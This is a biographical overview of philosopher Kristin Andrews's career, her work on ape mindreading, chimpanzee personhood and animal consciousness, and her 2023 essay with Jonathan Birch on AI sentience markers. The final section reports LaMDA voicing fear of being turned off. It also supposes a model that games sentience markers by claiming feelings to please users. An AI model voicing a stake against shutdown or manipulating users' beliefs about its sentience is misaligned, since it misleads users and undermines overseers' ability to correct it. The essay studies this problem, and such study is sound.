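# Kristin Andrews: career and work on animal minds and AI sentience

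## Education, academic posts and professional roles, 1992 to 2026

Kristin Andrews is a philosopher who studies what nonhuman animals think and feel, how they understand one another, whether they have cultures and social norms, and how scientists could find out. She taught at York University in Toronto from 2002 and moved in 2025 to the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY), while on leave from York. Most of her books deal with apes or with the methods of animal research. In recent years she has also written and lectured on whether artificial intelligence could have feelings.

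In *Kristin Featured in People of YU*, Andrews explained why philosophers study animals by raising an old question: "How do I know anyone has a mind?" Each of us experiences only our own mind. We guess or infer that other people have minds, or just treat them as if they did, and most of us do the same with dogs and cats. Philosophers ask what justifies the belief. The same question arises about chatbots, where it is harder to answer because they share no evolutionary history with us. People who study animals have at least had practice in judging minds that cannot describe themselves. In 2023 Andrews and Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argued in the magazine *Aeon* that anyone who wants to understand sentience in AI should first understand it in animals.

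Andrews uses *consciousness* to mean having any subjective experience at all, so the term covers sentience, imagination and self-awareness. *Sentience* is the capacity for feelings that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as pleasure and pain. In the podcast episode *What is Animal Sentience?*, Andrew Rowan also counts neutral experiences, which brings sentience close to consciousness in general. The narrower sense is more useful for ethics because it picks out the beings whose experiences can be good or bad for them.

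*Comparative psychology* is the scientific study of the minds and behaviour of different animal species. Philosophers use its results as premises. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, Andrews and the philosopher Susana Monsó give the example of Jacob Beck, who argues from pigeons' ability to compare quantities that some mental content does not depend on concepts. Andrews has also written at length on how comparative psychologists ought to design and interpret their studies.

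### Education

Andrews received a BA in philosophy from Antioch College in Ohio in 1992. Antioch sends its students on work placements, and Andrews did one at the Kewalo Basin Marine Mammal Laboratory in Hawaii, a centre for research on dolphin cognition. Ten years later, according to her York University profile page, she gave a conference talk on whether dolphins understand *modus ponens* (the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q"). She proposed this as a test for mental representation.

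Andrews received an MA in philosophy from Western Michigan University in 1995 and published her first article, on great apes and the problem of other minds, in 1996. She then went to the University of Minnesota for a PhD in philosophy with a supporting programme in cognitive science. She completed her thesis, *Predicting Mind: Belief Attribution in Philosophy and Psychology*, in 2000 under the supervision of the philosopher of science Ronald Giere.

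Philosophers use the term *folk psychology* for the everyday ways in which people explain, predict and make sense of one another's behaviour. A nearly orthodox view in the 1990s was that people predict what others will do by working out what they believe and want. For example, someone who wants milk and thinks the shop is open will walk to the shop. If that is right, a creature that cannot attribute beliefs should be poor at predicting others. Andrews came to doubt this view, and by 2003 she was presenting a conference poster titled "Folk Psychology is Not a Predictive Device". Much of her later writing about apes reflects the same doubt.

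Some of Andrews's work as a doctoral student was closer to psychology than to philosophy. She and Peter Verbeek studied whether young children's understanding of false beliefs is associated with how they interact with their peers. A postdoctoral researcher also mentored her. Andrews recalled that the two met, read papers and discussed them, and that this became her model for supervising her own students, six at a time, with the aim of doing research together (York University, 2025).

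### From Appalachian State to York

Andrews's first post was an assistant professorship at Appalachian State University in Boone, North Carolina, from July 2000 to June 2002. She then moved to York, with encouragement from Anne Russon, a York psychologist who studies orangutans. The two later published together on the gestures of orangutans in Borneo.

Andrews became an assistant professor in 2002, an associate professor in 2004 and a professor in 2018, according to her April 2024 CV (Andrews, 2024). She directed York's graduate programme in philosophy in 2016 and 2017, and sat on the university's task force on artificial intelligence and society in 2018. Since 2006 she has organised a discussion group on animal cognition for researchers in the Toronto area.

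Her grants show her research moving from human beings to apes and other mammals, and then to animals much more distantly related to humans. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, Canada's federal funder for those fields, gave her $49,863 in 2005 for a project on folk psychology. The next two large awards, in 2013 and 2016, funded "Animals and Philosophy of Mind" and "Animals and Moral Practice", and a fourth, in 2022, funded "Normative Animals", a study of social norms in animal cultures. In 2019, the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave about US$234,000 for "Minds Without Spines", a project on invertebrates with Rachel Powell and Irina Mikhalevich.

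The reasoning behind Andrews's 2016 project is typical of her work. As she described it on her York University page, those who think that animals can take part in moral life usually point to empathy or sympathy, while those who deny it say that animals cannot govern themselves by thinking through principles. Andrews thought both sides took too narrow a view of human morality. Psychologists and anthropologists find more in it than sympathy and self-government, and philosophers had mostly left non-western traditions out of the comparison. She planned to establish what human morality involves, in all its variety, before asking which elements of it other species share. She added that any moral practice requires some sense that things ought to be a certain way, which is why social norms became the centre of her later research.

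### The York Research Chair

York University awards York Research Chairs to its own faculty. It set up the programme in 2015 as an internal counterpart to the Canada Research Chairs, through which the federal government supports leading researchers. The university's *York Research Chairs* describes two tiers, both with five-year terms. Tier 2 is mainly for emerging researchers within fifteen years of their first academic appointment. Tier 1 is for established leaders who are already full professors, so Andrews became eligible for it when she was promoted in 2018.

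Andrews held a Tier 2 York Research Chair from 2017 to 2022 and has held a Tier 1 chair since then, with a term running to 2027. The 2016 date sometimes given for her first appointment looks like a mistake, because she lists 2017 on her CV and the philosophy department published its notice, York University's *Professor Kristin Andrews appointed to York Research Chair*, in April of that year.

Andrews records modest grants of $100,000 for the first chair and $125,000 for the second. These fit the annual rates of $20,000 for Tier 2 and $25,000 for Tier 1 given in York University's *York Research Chairs Information Session* (2018). The chair also halves the holder's teaching, down to a minimum of one full course a year. Since a philosopher needs no laboratory, that time may well be worth more than the grant.

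York University's *YRC Program Guidelines 2021-22* (2021) required chairholders to enter an open competition for a second term rather than simply extend the first, and limited those with central funding to two terms. The university's later announcement, *York U elevates research excellence with appointment of York Research Chairs*, describes the chairs as renewable. Under the older rules, Andrews's tenure would end with her second chair in 2027, but it could continue if the chair is renewable.

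For the Tier 1 term, Andrews proposed to define social norms in a way that lets researchers look for them in animals. York University's *LA&PS Professor among latest York Research Chair appointees* notes that people often take norms to be uniquely human. A definition that requires language or explicit rules would exclude animals before researchers had observed them.

### The move to CUNY

In mid-May 2025 Andrews announced on Bluesky that she would become a professor at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY), in Manhattan, that autumn. The Graduate Center focuses on doctoral training, and Andrews said that training graduate students was one reason she was enthusiastic about the post. When the Graduate Center welcomed her in September, it said she had appointments in both philosophy and psychology. Her first course there was "Animal Consciousness and Society".

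Andrews has kept her posts at York while on leave. Her website lists her as Professor of Philosophy at the Graduate Center, and as York Research Chair in Animal Minds and Professor of Philosophy at York "(on leave)". Her speaker's biography in Interspecies Internet's *Listening to animals*, for a talk on 21 November 2026, gives the same arrangement. York's profile page is out of date and still lists her only as a York professor. Her tie to York is more than nominal, since a 2026 biography, the Parliament of the World's Religions' *Dr. Kristin Andrews*, still includes the York Research Chair programme among her sources of funding.

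Andrews gave the November talk with Marriah Alcantara, a doctoral student at York, on using machine learning to find out what animal signals mean. They set out the risks that such projects pose to animal communities. They also argue that two-way communication would require *radical translation*, which means working out an unknown language using only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings. Such translation, they argue, entails that the animals are rational beings who live in communities with norms. A sceptic could reply that a model might match calls to responses well enough to be useful without translating in this sense, but it is doubtful that this would amount to a conversation.

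### Societies, editorial work and honours

In 2022 Andrews helped create the Philosophy of Animal Minds and Behavior Association and became its founding director. The association supports philosophers and scientists interested in philosophical questions about minds across species. It first met in Madrid in April 2023 and met again in Santa Barbara in 2025. It also runs an essay prize for early-career researchers, and the journal *Biology & Philosophy* publishes the winning essay. The field already had a body with much the same aim, the Society for the Philosophy of Animal Minds. Andrews had passed on the news of its relaunch in 2014, according to The Brains Blog's *Rebooting the Society for the Philosophy of Animal Minds*.

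Andrews was president-elect of the Southern Society for Philosophy and Psychology in 2024 and 2025, and president for its 117th meeting, in Atlanta in February 2026. The society dates from 1904 and holds an annual meeting at which the two disciplines run parallel programmes and share some sessions. Robins (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, mentions William James as a member and John Watson as a past president. Watson founded behaviourism and wanted psychologists to stop talking about consciousness, so Andrews is a rather unexpected successor. For the 2026 meeting, the society scheduled her presidential address, a symposium on the philosophy of animal minds and another in honour of the primatologist Frans de Waal, with whom she had written on animal emotions for *Science* in 2022.

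Andrews has been a fellow of CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, since April 2023. She belongs to Future Flourishing, one of its long-running programmes for researchers from different disciplines. She told Kharrati (2024), in *Reach 2024*, that the programme had produced a number of rich working relationships. It also gave her an audience outside philosophy. At two CIFAR events in Cancún in December 2023, she argued that all animals are conscious.

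Andrews is a subject editor of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a free online reference work that specialists write and update, and she commissions entries on animal minds. Her own entry on animal cognition had grown to cover most of the field. When she became an editor, she gave several of its topics to other authors, and in 2021 she and Monsó replaced the entry with a new one.

Her honours include Western Michigan's Distinguished Alumni Award (2011) and the Canadian Philosophical Association's biennial book prize (2013), for *Do Apes Read Minds?*. In November 2015 she joined the Royal Society of Canada's College of New Scholars, Artists and Scientists. The College recognises people at an earlier stage of their careers than the Society's fellows, and membership of it is not the same as a fellowship. She has also held these visiting posts:

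- Macquarie University, Sydney: visiting fellow at the Center for Agency, Value, and Ethics, February 2015.
- London School of Economics: visiting professor at the Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science, September 2021 to May 2022, the setting for her work with Birch.
- Ruhr-Universität Bochum, Germany: visiting international professor, August 2022 to July 2025.
- University of Cagliari, Italy: visiting professor in the law department, June 2023, with lectures on norms and animal welfare.

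Outside the universities, Andrews co-wrote a court brief supporting legal personhood for chimpanzees and helped launch the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in 2024. Her longest-standing commitment of this kind is to orangutans, which she and Russon studied. Since 2008 she has sat on the board of the Borneo Orangutan Society Canada, which works to conserve orangutans and their habitat and teaches the public about them.

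## Books on ape minds, scientific method and chimpanzee personhood, 1996 to 2020

Andrews's 1996 article on great apes and other minds appeared in a special issue of the journal *Etica & Animali* on the Great Ape Project, a campaign for basic rights for apes. Its full title, which she gives in *Publications by Topic*, begins "The First Step in the Case for Great Ape Equality". She didn't write about the legal side of that case until 2018. Between those years she wrote mainly about what apes understand of one another and how anyone could find out what they understand.

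### Orangutan pantomime

*Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012) opens with a dirty young orangutan in Borneo who wants his head cleaned. He hands a leaf to a human, who brushes off some of the dirt. When he hands over another leaf, the human does nothing, so he takes it back, rubs it on his own head and returns it. The human then cleans his head.

The case comes from Andrews's work with Anne Russon. For *Orangutan Pantomime*, published in print in 2011, they searched 20 years of records on ex-captive orangutans living free or partly free in the forest, looking for gestures in which the animals acted out their meaning. According to AnimalWise's *Pantomiming Primates* (2011), more than 7,000 hours of observation yielded 18 clear cases, 14 addressed to humans and four to other orangutans. Most followed a failed request. Russon and Andrews classed seven as deceptive.

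An adolescent orangutan named Siti gave a half-eaten coconut to a technician, who handed it back for her to finish. She poked at it feebly, though she had been managing before, and offered it again. When he refused a second time, she chopped at the coconut with a palm stalk, as a person would with a machete. Another orangutan, Kikan, acted out the treatment that a conservationist had given her injured foot a week earlier. In York University's *Professors Anne Russon and Kristin Andrews' study shows how orangutans use mime* (2010), Russon commented that Kikan was not asking for anything and seemed to be sharing a memory.

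Russon and Andrews concluded that pantomimes can express content with the structure of a sentence, such as "do this to that, with this tool". The evidence is suggestive but thin. Eighteen cases in 7,000 hours is about one every 400 hours, although the original observers were not studying communication and may have missed some. The animals also had long experience of people, and the claim that Siti was faking depends on human interpretation. Researchers still dispute how much such gestures represent. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?*, published in 2026, challenges the idea that a bonobo's moving hand stands for the body of the animal it is directing. It argues that in many cases the ape is more plausibly miming its own act of directing, from its own point of view.

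### Reading people instead of minds

*Mindreading*, or theory of mind, means attributing mental states such as beliefs to others, often to predict what they will do. Philosophers usually mean *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that the shop is open or hoping that it will rain. Andrews had come to doubt the orthodox view that folk psychology consists of attributing these attitudes. Some philosophers held that people do this with a tacit theory of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, and others that people do it by imagining themselves in the other person's place.

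Andrews set out her alternative to both in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, which won the Canadian Philosophical Association's prize. She predicts that her daughter will wake at seven because her daughter normally does, and that a taxi driver she has never met will take her home because she knows what taxi drivers do. Neither prediction requires her to consider what anyone believes. Drawing on social psychology, she describes four such methods: people predict from the situation, from what they would do themselves, from stereotypes and from character traits. Emotions, moods, past behaviour and social norms also help. She calls this view *pluralistic folk psychology*. In a blog post of the same name, she concedes that pluralism is rather vague, since it amounts to saying that everything is very complicated.

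In *Reading people or reading minds*, a summary of the book, Andrews illustrates the contrast with two examples from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes reads Irene Adler's mind when he stages a fire at her house. He expects her to run to a photograph because she wants to keep it safe and knows where it is. When he looks for Neville St. Clair, a respectable man last seen at the window of an opium den, he reasons from the sort of man St. Clair is. Andrews thinks that in everyday life we mostly understand people in the second way.

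Andrews argues that belief attribution serves mainly to explain behaviour, especially odd behaviour. This goes against the common assumption that prediction and explanation are the same process run in opposite directions. Following the primatologist Alison Jolly, she holds that understanding beliefs benefited our ancestors through cooperation and social learning. Someone who can see the reason for a neighbour's strange new habit, such as cooking with fire, may tolerate it and then adopt it. A well-known alternative hypothesis is that our ancestors came to understand beliefs because doing so helped them outwit rivals, but an early human could learn to keep food by staying quiet about it without understanding why this works.

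On Andrews's account, a creature is a folk psychologist to some degree if it can tell agents from other things and has some success in predicting, interpreting or coordinating with them. Apes may therefore qualify even if they never attribute a belief. If folk psychology were mindreading, by contrast, a creature would either have it or lack it.

The obvious objection is that we may still be attributing beliefs without noticing when we make these predictions. Andrews's example of predicting from the situation is a cyclist just back from a long ride, who will probably want water and a shower. Van Leeuwen (2013), reviewing *Do Apes Read Minds?*, replies that we expect the cyclist to go to the kitchen only because we assume he knows where it is. If he didn't know the house, we would expect him to ask. Calling someone selfish arguably involves attributing desires, too. Many cognitive scientists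 think we make these attributions through a fast, unconscious system.

Andrews cites experiments by Ian Apperly and colleagues in which adults took longer to answer questions about what an actor believed than about where an object was, unless the experimenters had told them to keep track of the belief. These results give her some support, because they are hard to reconcile with the idea that we track beliefs automatically all the time. Van Leeuwen notes that she needs to show only that people *sometimes* predict without attributing beliefs, but he thinks she has not established even that. The cyclist example does seem to require attributing some knowledge, but it is much less clear that the sleeping daughter example does.

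### Do apes understand false beliefs?

Researchers usually test whether a subject understands belief by seeing if it can predict what someone with a false belief will do, because a prediction based only on the facts would be wrong. Apes had repeatedly failed such tests when Andrews wrote her book, but they passed one in 2016.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed apes short films and used an infrared eye-tracker to record where they looked. To hold the apes' attention, the films featured a fight between a man and an unfamiliar ape-like character called King Kong. King Kong hid in one of two haystacks, then moved to the other. The man saw the move in one version and was away in the other. King Kong then left altogether before the man came back to search. The man therefore falsely believed that King Kong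 was in the second haystack if he had seen the move, and in the first if he had not, so an ape could not succeed by always looking at the first or the last hiding place. The researchers measured which haystack the ape looked at first as the man walked up the middle, giving no sign of where he was heading.

The researchers tested 40 apes (19 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and seven orangutans). Thirty looked at either haystack, and 20 of these looked first at the one where the man wrongly thought King Kong was. That result fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.098). In a second experiment, King Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. Of the 30 apes tested, 22 looked at either box, and 17 of these looked first at the one where the man wrongly thought the stone was (p = 0.016). For the 29 apes that took part in both experiments, the combined result was statistically significant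 (p = 0.001).

A year later, Buttelmann and colleagues found a similar result in apes' actions, reported in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*. An experimenter put an object in a box, and an assistant moved it to another box, either in front of the experimenter or behind his back. The experimenter then struggled to open the first box, which was now empty. Apes opened the box containing the object more often when he had not seen the switch.

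Andrews replied in a short 2018 commentary that apes may *track* false beliefs without understanding them. On her account, beliefs can be true or false, cause action together with desires, and depend on how the believer represents things. If Loberfeld is the tooth fairy, for example, someone who does not know this can believe that Loberfeld weighs 150 pounds without believing that the tooth fairy does. Attributing beliefs properly means keeping track of such differences, and the experiments did not require the apes to do that. An ape could reason more simply that the person is trying to open the box where he last saw the object, that people look for things where they last saw them, and that he must therefore want the object.

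Andrews rejects explanations that leave apes with no grasp of other minds, and her alternative still credits them with understanding goals and perception. Krupenye and colleagues had acknowledged that a rule about where agents search could in principle explain their result, though they thought it fitted badly with the rest of the evidence on apes. Kano (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, addressed the same rule with a test in which apes drew on their own experience of a barrier, either see-through or opaque, to anticipate what an actor behind it would do. This makes it less likely that the apes were following a rule learned from watching people's outward behaviour. It does not refute Andrews, because an ape could work out what the actor had *seen* without representing what he *believed*.

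Andrews argues that if belief attribution serves mainly to explain behavior, researchers should look for it in apes that are puzzled when a companion does something strange, investigate, and then seem satisfied. She admits that such situations are hard to set up in a laboratory. Much of the evidence would have to come from field reports, which many scientists distrust.

### The textbook and the handbook

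*The Animal Mind* (2015) is a textbook that grew out of a decade of Andrews's teaching. It introduces the main disputes in philosophy of mind through animal research, such as studies of scrub jays that hide food from likely thieves and dogs that learn the names of hundreds of objects. In a review, Johnson (2015) thought the book was more than a textbook, since Andrews also judges the quality of the research and of the philosophers' arguments. For the second edition, in 2020, she added a chapter on animal culture and new sections on tool use and the evolution of consciousness.

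She edited *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Animal Minds* (2017) with Jacob Beck, a philosopher and colleague at York who works on perception and on thought without language, and whose arguments draw on pigeons' sense of quantity. Each of the handbook's 49 new essays introduces a topic and argues for a position on it. The essays cover mental representation, reasoning, consciousness, mindreading, communication, culture, method and ethics. In her chapter, Andrews asks whether chimpanzees reason about belief.

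In *Books*, Andrews gives the editors' reasons for producing *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Animal Minds*. The philosophical one is that a theory of mind based only on human cases is likely to mistake human peculiarities for features of minds in general. The editors also say we have a duty to understand the animals we live among. Fischer, reviewing the handbook, recalled that Robert Lurz's 2009 collection was the only one of its kind when it came out, and that books on the subject were still scarce.

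### Kiko, Tommy and the concept of a person

Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, has asked courts in New York State for habeas corpus hearings on behalf of two captive chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. In a habeas corpus hearing, a court decides whether someone's detention is lawful. The procedure protects only legal persons, and under the law everything is either a person or a thing. The courts accepted that chimpanzees resemble humans in emotion and cognition but refused to count them as persons.

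In 2018 Andrews and 16 other philosophers submitted a brief to New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. Thirteen authors expanded it into *Chimpanzee Rights: The Philosophers' Brief*. One of them was Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on the moral and legal status of animals and, more recently, of AI systems. The book examines four grounds on which judges had denied chimpanzees personhood: species, contract, community and capacities.

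The first ground is that only humans are persons. The authors object that a species is a biological grouping, and that belonging to one does not explain why anyone should have rights. Under the contract argument, rights depend on bearing duties, which chimpanzees cannot do. But infants cannot bear duties either, and only those who are already persons can make a contract. One court answered that infants at least belong to the human community. But if belonging matters, Kiko and Tommy have a claim too, since humans brought them into their community and kept them there. The authors also argue that chimpanzees have enough of the capacities relevant to personhood, including a degree of autonomy.

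In May 2018 the court declined to hear the appeal, which left the lower courts' rulings in place. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the refusal but wrote separately that a chimpanzee is plainly not just a thing, and that the courts would not be able to avoid the question forever.

In her own account of personhood, summarised in *Research*, Andrews treats *person* as a cluster concept: something qualifies by having enough of a set of features, none of them essential. Lacking language, for instance, would not by itself rule a chimpanzee out. She also regards persons as a social kind and personhood as having several dimensions, and she has since applied the idea to robots and AI. The account fits her earlier work, where seeing someone as a person meant seeing a flexible, self-moving agent with its own character. It is less convenient for a judge, who has to answer yes or no and would want to know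 how many features are enough.

### From anthropectomy to the presumption of consciousness

Animal researchers learn to beware of anthropomorphism, the error of giving an animal human traits that it lacks. Andrews and the York philosopher Brian Huss call the opposite error, denying an animal a human-like trait that it has, *anthropectomy*, from the Greek for "human" and "cut out". In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* (2014), they ask whether scientists have any good reason to fear anthropomorphism more than anthropectomy.

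The usual reason for thinking anthropomorphism is worse than anthropectomy comes from statistics. A researcher testing whether chimpanzees have some trait starts with a *null hypothesis*, normally that they lack it, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one. Students learn that Type I errors are worse, so anthropomorphism seems to be the worse mistake.

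In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, a shorter version of the argument from 2013, Andrews and Huss argue that this reasoning confuses failing to reject a hypothesis, which makes no claim about whether it is true, with asserting it. The statement that no animal has the trait is a claim, and it is false if some animal has it. They call this a Type IIA error, and anthropectomy is an error of this kind. One could instead define a Type II error as *accepting* a false null hypothesis, but then Type I and Type II errors are both false claims, and neither is worse than the other.

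It is also not obvious which hypothesis should be the null. A standard textbook advises choosing the dull outcome, but some people would be amazed if apes could read minds, and others would be just as amazed if our closest relatives shared none of our psychology.

The argument works against sceptics who make flat denials, and Andrews and Huss quote one paper that concludes that nonhuman animals never acquired our way of reinterpreting the world. It does not work against researchers who really do stay agnostic, nor does it support a default in the animals' favour. Bausman and Halina (2018) go further in *Not Null Enough*, arguing that statistical null hypotheses get special treatment because of the experimental and mathematical setting in which researchers use them. They argue that "apes lack this ability" is usually only a "pseudo-null", which researchers call the null because it is simple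 and then accept until someone refutes it. If that is right, "apes have this ability" does not deserve special treatment either. *Advancing paleoanthropology beyond default nulls* (2025) applies similar reasoning to extinct human species, rejecting a proposal to presume that all of them had modern minds and favouring judgements based on the evidence in each case.

In *How to Study Animal Minds*, Andrews (2020) expands the complaint about one kind of error into a programme for all of comparative psychology. She criticises the ban on anthropomorphism and Morgan's canon, the rule that scientists should prefer the cognitively simpler explanation of what an animal does. She argues that both encourage a double standard. Scientists say that humans have "episodic" memory, for example, but that a jay that remembers what it hid, where and when has only "episodic-like" memory. Both rules also make it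 easy to treat animals as objects. Psychologists let infants sit with a caregiver during a test to keep them calm, yet they often test social animals alone and then compare the animals' scores with the infants'.

Her remedy is to *premise* consciousness, that is, to presume from the outset that the animals in a study are conscious. She considers three reasons for refusing:

- **We can never be sure that animals have minds.** The same is true of other people, and anthropologists carry on regardless. Every science rests on some assumptions that it cannot prove.
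- **Science can do without the question.** If consciousness affects what animals do, a science that ignores it will leave out a cause of the behaviour it studies.
- **Only speech is evidence of consciousness.** Doctors and psychologists already accept other evidence for infants and for patients who cannot speak.

The comparison with infants matters a good deal to Andrews. In *Studying the scientists who study comparative psychology* she mentions a talk, "What comparative cognition can learn from developmental psychology", on this chapter.

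Mikhalevich, who worked with Andrews on the invertebrate project, accepts the central claim of *How to Study Animal Minds* that taking consciousness seriously makes for better science, but her review raises objections that have some force. She argues that doubt about animal consciousness goes beyond the general problem of other minds, because people can report what they feel, which gives us some extra reason to think them conscious, and because animals' brains differ from ours. She also separates two questions that Andrews treats as one: whether scientists can study animal consciousness at all, and whether a researcher studying something else, such as memory, should assume it. Mikhalevich thinks the answer to the second should depend on the theoretical grounds for thinking the species conscious, how a mistake either way would affect the study, and whether the experiment could hurt the animal.

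This objection is strongest for animals that are least like apes. Few people would object to presuming that a chimpanzee is conscious, but the case for a worm has to rest on something other than its likeness to an infant. Still, by 2024 Andrews was proposing that scientists adopt the working hypothesis that all animals are conscious.

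## How Andrews came to write about AI sentience, 1998 to 2023

### Chess computers, robots and a task force

The earliest item about machines on Andrews's CV is a conference poster from November 1998, when she was still a doctoral student. Its title was "Does the Chess-playing Computer Have a Theory of Mind?" (Andrews 2024). The conference, in Newfoundland, was about the work of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who often used chess computers as an example. He pointed out that we can predict such a computer's moves by supposing that it knows the rules and wants to win, and he called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. Andrews asked whether the computer itself attributes a mind to anyone.

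An ordinary chess program calculates the opponent's best reply to each possible move and chooses its move accordingly. It can predict another player's moves very well without attributing beliefs to that player. This makes it a useful example for anyone who doubts, as Andrews was starting to, that prediction depends on mindreading.

Andrews returned to AI through her work on chimpanzees. Her list of media coverage includes a December 2017 NBC News article on "robot rights" by Dan Falk, a science journalist who had covered the case of the chimpanzee Tommy in 2014. It also includes a February 2018 piece on social rights for robots in the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist*, published the same year as the chimpanzee brief.

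Andrews applies the cluster account of personhood to robots and AIs as well as animals. On this account, being a machine does not by itself rule out being a person, so it is easy to see how her work on animal minds led to AI. Personhood in this sense is a different question from sentience, though. A robot with a recognisable character and a settled place in a community might have a fair claim to be a person before anyone knew whether it could feel pain.

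In 2018 York University set up an Artificial Intelligence and Society Task Force, led by law professor Pina D'Agostino and vision scientist James Elder. The university's news site, YFile, listed Andrews as the only member from the philosophy department. The provost and the vice-president for research wanted recommendations by spring 2019, but the final report, *Fostering the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in November 2021. The ethics of AI was one of its ten topics. The main recommendations were about hiring, buildings, degree programmes, links with industry, and new research units on subjects such as social robots. They don't show what Andrews then thought about machine minds.

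### Jonathan Birch and the talks of 2023

In 2021 and 2022, Andrews held a visiting post at the London research centre that Jonathan Birch belongs to. According to Porchlight's *About Jonathan Birch*, he leads Foundations of Animal Sentience, an EU-funded project that aims to develop better ways of studying what animals feel and to use the results in animal welfare law. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 drew on a review he led for the UK government in 2021. He was also a member of a working group on AI sentience in 2022 and 2023.

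Birch was already working on sentience in both animals and AI, but the talks that Andrews lists for her months in London are about animals' norms, cultures, welfare and consciousness. AI first appears among her invited talks in April 2023, when she spoke "On Sentience Markers in AI and Animals" at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in San Francisco. That year she and Birch also published "Consciousness beyond the human case" with ten others in the journal *Current Biology*.

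In October 2023 Andrews spoke at Princeton University, at what she calls in *News* the first conference on the ethics of animals and AI. She discussed using machine learning to "decode" animal signals, as the Earth Species Project hopes to do. This interest is separate from AI sentience, because the worry is what people might do to animals with a new tool, whether or not the tool has feelings. Andrews returned to this worry in her November 2026 talk with Alcantara.

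### The *Aeon* essay

Andrews lists her 2023 essay with Birch as "What has feelings?", and York's YFile published the full text. The essay opens with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been talking to LaMDA, one of the company's language models. LaMDA produced text that described a "very deep fear of being turned off" and compared being turned off to death. Lemoine came to believe the system was sentient and needed protection, and in 2022 he leaked the transcript. Google fired him for breaking its data security policies and called his claims "wholly unfounded".

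Andrews and Birch do not think Lemoine was right. They are interested because many more people will soon form the same belief about other systems, and nobody knows what evidence would show whether those people are right. Comparative psychologists have worked on a similar problem for decades, so Andrews and Birch begin with that field's methods.

No single test shows that an animal is sentient. Scientists look instead for *markers*, observable features of behaviour or of the body whose presence raises the probability of sentience, much as a doctor looks for several symptoms of one disease. The method is most advanced for pain, and the essay gives three examples:

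- **Wound tending.** The animal nurses and protects an injury until it heals.
- **Motivational trade-offs.** The animal gives up something it values, such as a good resting place, to get away from a harmful stimulus, but only once the stimulus is severe enough. A simple reflex would not depend on what the animal stood to lose.
- **Conditioned place preference.** The animal comes to avoid a place where it felt the effects of something harmful, and to favour a place where it could get a pain-relieving drug.

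These behaviours count as markers because pain makes us nurse wounds, change our priorities, avoid certain places and value relief. When an animal shows the same pattern of responses, pain is a natural explanation. Evidence of this kind has changed people's minds about invertebrates, and UK law now recognises octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient.

If someone built a robot rat that passed every test a real rat passes, Andrews and Birch think that whether scientists could apply the same markers to it would depend on how it works. The markers might carry over if engineers *emulated* an animal's brain neuron by neuron, reproducing everything it does in software, as a PC can run a program that does everything a Game Boy does. Researchers made an early attempt in 2014 with a nematode worm, and used the emulation to control a Lego robot. Andrews and Birch argue that if an emulation of a larger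 brain showed the same pain markers as the original animal, we ought to take the possibility of pain seriously, and that the change from carbon to silicon would not be a good enough reason to refuse precautions.

A language model, by contrast, is organised completely differently from a brain, and it produces text by drawing on patterns in an enormous body of human writing. This leads to what they call the *gaming problem*. A system trained on human data can reproduce the signs of sentience without being sentient, so those signs stop counting as evidence. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. LaMDA's training data were full of descriptions of feelings that human readers find believable, so one would expect it to produce similar descriptions.

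How strongly a marker supports sentience depends on the ratio of its probability in a sentient system to its probability in one that feels nothing. For a crab guarding a wound, the ratio is presumably well above 1. A model built to write what a person would write is likely to talk of fear whether or not it feels any, so the ratio is close to 1, and the transcript barely changes the probability that the model is sentient. For the same reason, gaming is not evidence against sentience.

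Stranger outputs are also weak evidence of sentience. Andrews and Birch imagine asking a model for advertising copy about a soldering iron, and the model replying that it is miserable and wants its user to recognise it as a person. This would be disturbing, but the training data already includes many discussions of how an AI might convince people it is sentient, and the essay itself would soon be among them. Even if the model kept complaining, that would not prove it was sentient, because a system whose objective is to maximise user satisfaction might learn that users are happier when they believe they have a sentient companion.

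The same problem arises with facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London have built a robotic patient whose face looks pained when a trainee doctor presses too hard. It registers the pressure and maps it to an expression modelled on a typical human response. A person's wince is good evidence of pain because pain normally causes it, whereas this mapping produces the robot's wince without any pain.

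Andrews and Birch conclude that tests for AI will have to go beyond behaviour and examine features that a system cannot pick up by imitation, such as the kinds of computation it performs or the format in which it represents information. A theory of consciousness ought to identify which features matter. According to global workspace theory, one leading candidate, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when its owner represents being in it. But scientists developed both to fit evidence from humans, and that evidence does not settle how to extend them to anything else. Even if everyone agreed on one theory, we would know only what separates conscious from unconscious processing in humans, not which of those differences are essential to consciousness and which are accidents of the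 human brain.

Biologists who study the origin of life have the same difficulty, which they call the *N = 1 problem*. All known life has a common origin, so they cannot tell whether DNA, say, is necessary for life or just what life here happens to use. Consciousness researchers tend to study humans, monkeys and rats, but the common ancestor of all mammals was very probably conscious, so consciousness in these species is all a variant of one evolved instance.

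Andrews and Birch suggest solving this problem by studying convergent evolution, in which similar traits evolve separately in different lineages. Vision has probably evolved at least 40 times, and lenses have appeared repeatedly, which shows how important they are to seeing. Sentience also seems to be an adaptation, because the strength of our feelings roughly matches our biological needs. A serious injury, for example, hurts far more than an uncomfortable seat. If sentience is useful, it may have evolved several times, perhaps once each in vertebrates, arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and cephalopods such as octopuses. Any features of architecture or computation found in all three groups might be necessary for sentience. A theory based on those features could then provide markers of sentience in AI that can't be gamed.

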